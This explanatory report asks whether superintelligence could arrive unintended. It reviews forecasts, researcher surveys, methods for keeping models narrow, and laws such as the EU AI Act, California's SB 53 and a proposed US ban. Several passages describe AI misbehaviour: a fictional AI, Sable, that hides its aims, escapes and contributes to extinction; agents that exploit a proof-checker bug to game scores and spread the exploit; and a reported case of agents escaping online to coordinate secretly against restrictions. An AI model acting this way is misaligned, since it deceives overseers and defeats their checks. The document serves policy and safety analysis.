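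The update also has a simple model of when the Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The model subtracts 1 from these figures, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and assumes that the result doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the Automated Coder would take about 44 months to arrive. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well.

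These dates are based on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. They are forecasts of when a determined developer could succeed, so they leave out the possibility that people change their minds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a darker story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company, Galvanic, trains an AI called Sable and sets it to work on hard math problems with enormous computing power. During the run, Sable works out how to pursue its own aims and hides this from the company. It later escapes, gathers resources and helps to bring about human extinction. Galvanic succeeded in building a very capable AI that could reason for a long time, but it did not intend Sable's aims. It also misjudged what the system could do in a single run, which is a form of overshoot.

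A scenario could involve any of the four senses of "unintended", but *AI 2027* and the Sable story both start with companies trying to build powerful general systems. Details make such stories easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a story contained twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance of all being right would be about 12%. It is fairer to judge a scenario by its main mechanism, as its authors do when they compare its pace with events.

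### Surveys of researchers

Surveys avoid relying on one group's assumptions, but the answers depend heavily on the wording of the questions. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that by 2027 machines without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance by 2047. Their combined answer to a similar question about every occupation gave a 50% chance only by 2116.

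A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so this gap of 69 years shows that a single date is not very reliable. The answers also change quickly. A year earlier, the 50% date for the question about tasks was 2060.

Both questions used a standard well above the median-person standard for AGI and closer to superintelligence. Respondents were asked to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Neither question distinguished a machine that someone meant to build from one that surprised its makers, so the dates aren't evidence for any of the four senses.

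### Routes and obstacles

Genewein and colleagues map four routes from AGI to superintelligence and the main uncertainty about each, without committing to a date. The last column of this table adds the sense of "unintended" that best fits each route.

| Route | Main uncertainty | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power, larger models and more data | How far greater scale will improve abilities | Overshoot |
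| A new kind of algorithm | Breakthroughs are very hard to predict | Overshoot |
| Groups of agents | Researchers poorly understand how complex systems behave | Collective emergence |
| Recursive self-improvement | There is no historical precedent | Overshoot |

Several of these could happen at once, and progress on one could speed up another. Forecasters can fit a model to past data only for the first, so numerical forecasts probably describe deliberate scaling better than surprises. The map omits spontaneous and accidental emergence because it starts from systems that are already general.

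Genewein and colleagues also list seven possible obstacles:

- Developers may run out of good training data.
- Money, chips or energy may not grow fast enough.
- Today's neural networks may be the wrong approach.
- Research may get harder as the easy ideas run out.
- AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones.
- Developers may be unable to evaluate systems that are better than people.
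- Governments or companies may deliberately slow down.

The least familiar obstacle concerns concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as is used today, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If this limit is real, an individual system might stay near the human level, although a large group of such systems could still go well beyond it.

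The evaluation problem is the most relevant to intention. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Many of the others copied the trick, though some reported the cheating and eventually organised a boycott. A developer who looked only at the scores would have greatly overestimated the agents' mathematical ability and not known that they could find and share an exploit. Poor evaluation could slow progress, as Genewein and colleagues warn, but it could also let abilities grow without the developer realising.

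Of the seven obstacles, only deliberate slowdown depends directly on what people want. The other six could stop a developer who was determined to build a superintelligence, or happen to prevent one that nobody planned.

### Why there is no good number for unintended arrival

The probability that a superintelligence arrives unintended is the product of two others:

P(arrives unintended) = P(arrives) × P(unintended, if it arrives)

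Cotra, the AI Futures Project and the researchers who answered Grace's survey offered evidence about the first factor, or about a milestone on the way to it, but none estimated the second factor. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, and Genewein and colleagues did not divide their routes into intended and unintended ones.

Forecasters can't estimate the second factor from past cases because no superintelligence has ever arrived. Smaller surprises are more common, but developers rarely publish what they expected a model to do before they trained it, so nobody can tell from the finished model how far it exceeded their plans. The most useful evidence is also often secret, as it was in METR's study of Anthropic.

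A forecaster would also have to decide what counts as unintended. If a company expects a superintelligence in five years and gets one in two, some people would call the arrival unintended and others would call it merely early. The second factor could be large if such cases count, and tiny if only spontaneous and accidental emergence counts.

Companies could begin to fill the gap by recording, before each major training run, which abilities they expect the model to have and which they don't, then comparing this record with the results. After a few dozen runs, the comparisons would show how often models exceed their developers' plans and by how much. They would be good evidence about ordinary overshoot, but much weaker evidence about a jump as large as the one from general AI to superintelligence.

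## Can developers or lawmakers keep a system narrow?

A record of how often models exceed their developers' plans would be useful, but it would describe models that already exist. A law against trying to build a superintelligence would not stop models from exceeding those plans either. A start-up that wants a better tool for reading hospital records isn't trying to build a superintelligence, and neither is a company whose purchasing agent joins a network of other companies' agents. If general ability can arise unintentionally, a rule has to limit what a system can do or what goes into making it, whatever its makers intended.

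### Limiting what a model learns

The simplest technical way to keep a system narrow is to train it only on data from one domain. This worked for AlphaZero and Othello-GPT because their games contained nothing else to learn. It is less dependable with text, since even specialised documents take many skills to write.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists narrow knowledge among several ways to make an AI agent safer. Developers could also restrict the actions it can take, limit how far ahead it can plan, or have another AI check each action before it happens. For these checks, the paper proposes a "Scientist AI", which would have extensive knowledge of the world but no goals, and would only estimate how likely claims are to be true. To stop its predictions from influencing events, operators could ask it what would happen in an imagined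 world where it did not exist. This plan restricts the system's agency but not its generality, so it would not keep the system narrow.

Developers can also start with broad data and remove chosen subjects. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biology that might help someone make a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and the researchers found no damage to unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted as many as 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pre-training have rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. But the filtered models could still use the missing information if it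 appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might easily put it.

Filtering of this kind removes a danger without making a model narrow. A model trained without material on dangerous viruses can still write programs and draft contracts. To make it narrow, developers would have to remove nearly everything from its training data. Filters also let some material through. OpenAI found that GPT-2 had learned some French from the few French pages its filter missed.

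A third method is to have a general model write the training data for a specialised one. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, under a hundredth of GPT-2's size, learned from these stories to write fluent ones of their own, but learned no chemistry or programming. A company could similarly have a general model write conversations about train timetables, then use them to train a model that understands passengers' questions and little else.

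However, the general model can pass on more than its developers intend. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained a copy of the original model on these lists, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models, so developers can probably avoid it by not building the specialised model from the general one. The experiment transferred a preference rather than an ability, but it shows that people can't always read a model's training data and tell what it will learn.

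### Restricting a combination of properties

These methods only help developers who want a narrow system. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes rules for those who don't. Aguirre, a physicist, describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In full AGI, all three would match or exceed those of the best humans, a much higher bar than matching the median person. He would restrict systems that combine the three and encourage "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of them. The examples in this table are illustrative.

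| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A protein predictor such as AlphaFold | Low | Low | High | Allowed |
| A skilled self-driving car | High | Low | High | Allowed |
| An expert chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High | Allowed |
| An agent that could run almost any business alone | High | High | High | Restricted |

Aguirre would enforce the restriction partly through strict liability, under which developers must pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they took all reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would get "safe harbours", or exemptions. He also wants hard caps on the computing power used to train or run an AI. Security features in AI chips could help enforce the caps, because only a handful of companies make these chips.

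Strict liability works well for unintended systems because the court doesn't have to ask what the developer meant to build. But it applies only after something has gone wrong, and a company that wrongly believes its product is narrow has no reason to fear liability beforehand.

A system with two of the properties can also easily gain the third, since a customer can turn an expert chatbot into an agent by giving it a goal and a web browser. Aguirre accepts that companies will combine tools into larger systems, provided people still oversee them. If that oversight became a formality, a network of permitted tools could turn into a patchwork AGI.

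### Why companies prefer general models

Even developers with a narrow purpose often prefer a general model, because it may do the specialised work better. In 2023 the financial company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model it had trained on general text and a large collection of financial documents. GPT-4, which had no such specialisation, soon beat it on several financial tests.

General models can also be cheaper. Suppose a general model costs 100 million dollars to train and has a million business customers, while a specialised one costs a million dollars and has a thousand. The training cost per customer is 100 dollars for the general model and 1,000 dollars for the specialised one, so a customer with a narrow need gets a better price on the general model, even though it is much more general than the customer needs.

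This objection doesn't hold for every job. Researchers predict protein structures with specialized systems, not chatbots, and a small model that does one job well can cost much less to run. For jobs that involve language, though, voluntarily keeping a system narrow will usually cost money. Aguirre's liability rules are meant to change this by adding the cost of a general agent's risks to its price.

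### Laws that define generality or count computation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally qualifies if its developers used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much computation was used to train it, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

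The Act has a higher tier for models with "systemic risk", and developers of these models must evaluate and reduce the dangers. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also add smaller models on other grounds.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a single, higher compute threshold. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To qualify as a foundation model under the law, a model must be trained on broad data and "designed for generality of output".

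That wording matters for accidental emergence. The European definition depends on what a model can do, so it could cover a system whose developers sincerely thought it was specialised. In California, the same developers could argue that they never designed their system to be general. The European definition also has a gap, because it excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That might exclude a company's in-house research agents, which are the models most likely to speed up AI development.

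Training computation appeals to lawmakers as a measure because a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But it is a poor measure of generality, because a company could use an enormous amount of computation to train a chess program.

Training compute is also becoming a worse measure of ability. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were among the most capable anywhere. He was responding to similar disclosures by OpenAI (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used "considerably less" (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

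Most of the year's Claude models would therefore fall below California's threshold. The law still applies to Anthropic, because a single model above 10^26 operations makes it a frontier developer, and one commenter on the post thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded that. But duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as publishing a report when it comes out, would not cover the smaller ones. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would be in Europe's higher tier but outside California's definition.

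Better algorithms will widen the gap. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations will take 10^25 after about 25 months, or after about 15 months if it improves sixfold a year. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models every year. Lawmakers could keep lowering it, but a lower threshold covers more developers who pose little risk. backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large groups of chips would fail for the same reason, because a secret project could use a smaller group. The commenter replies that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities need, which outsiders can only guess.

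Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a model's average score at predicting text. Each company would agree not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as extra computation, so these limits avoid the main weakness of compute thresholds. However, Kaplan points out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its model much more capable.

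### A ban on superintelligence and its precursors

Some lawmakers want to prohibit superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026.

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed before the bill was introduced. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed banning systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That is closer to a definition of AGI, and today's best models might already meet it. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill as introduced covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains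 or tasks, and systems that could work out how to wipe out humanity or leave it powerless, and then do so. Developers would also have to stop work on any system that takes 10^25 or more operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and clear rules.

The bill also applies before a superintelligence exists. It bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, starting with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

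The bill's sponsors argue that companies are already losing control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. The sponsors say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. They also say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous, but had taken no meaningful steps to keep that promise. Employees of several AI companies support the bill, though *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gives it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

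The main criticism is that the bill would ban AI that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors describe current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", which is the first item on their list. This reading is hard to dispute, especially after METR's findings about Anthropic. Some supporters may welcome a ban on current models, since they want leading companies to stop. But "could lead to" also covers much more limited products. The start-up that sells faster calculations for graphics chips might greatly accelerate AI research with a program that can only speed up those calculations, so a law against superintelligence could ban a narrow system.

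According to Reason, the criminal penalties, which reach 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This helps against unintended systems, because a company that ignored signs of a dangerous ability could not defend itself by saying it had meant to build something else. A developer with no reason to suspect such an ability would probably not be reckless.

### Which rules would catch which accidents?

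The table compares the kinds of rule with the four senses of "unintended".

| Kind of rule | Spontaneous emergence | Accidental emergence | Collective emergence | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on trying to build a superintelligence | No | No | No | No |
| Compute threshold | Only if training is large enough | Only if training is large enough, and perhaps not in California | No, because it counts each model separately | Only if training is large enough |
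| Definition based on what a model can do | Yes, if someone tests for it | Yes, if someone tests for it | Rarely, because it applies to one model | Yes, but it doesn't separate general from superhuman |
| Ban on listed traits | Yes, if someone detects a trait | Yes, if someone detects a trait | Perhaps, if the network counts as a system | Yes, possibly early |
| Strict liability for combined properties | After harm | After harm | Unclear who would pay | After harm |

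Overshoot is the easiest of the four to regulate because it happens at companies that already know they are building powerful AI. Regulators can find these companies and require tests. Rules based on abilities could in principle also cover a specialised system that has become general, but only if small developers ran tests they see no need for. Regulators could require a few inexpensive tests outside the intended job for any model above a modest size, such as asking a hospital-records model to write a program.

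Collective emergence is the hardest case to cover, because every agent in a network could stay below the compute thresholds and pass its own tests. Even if a regulator identified the network, it would have to decide which companies to hold responsible.
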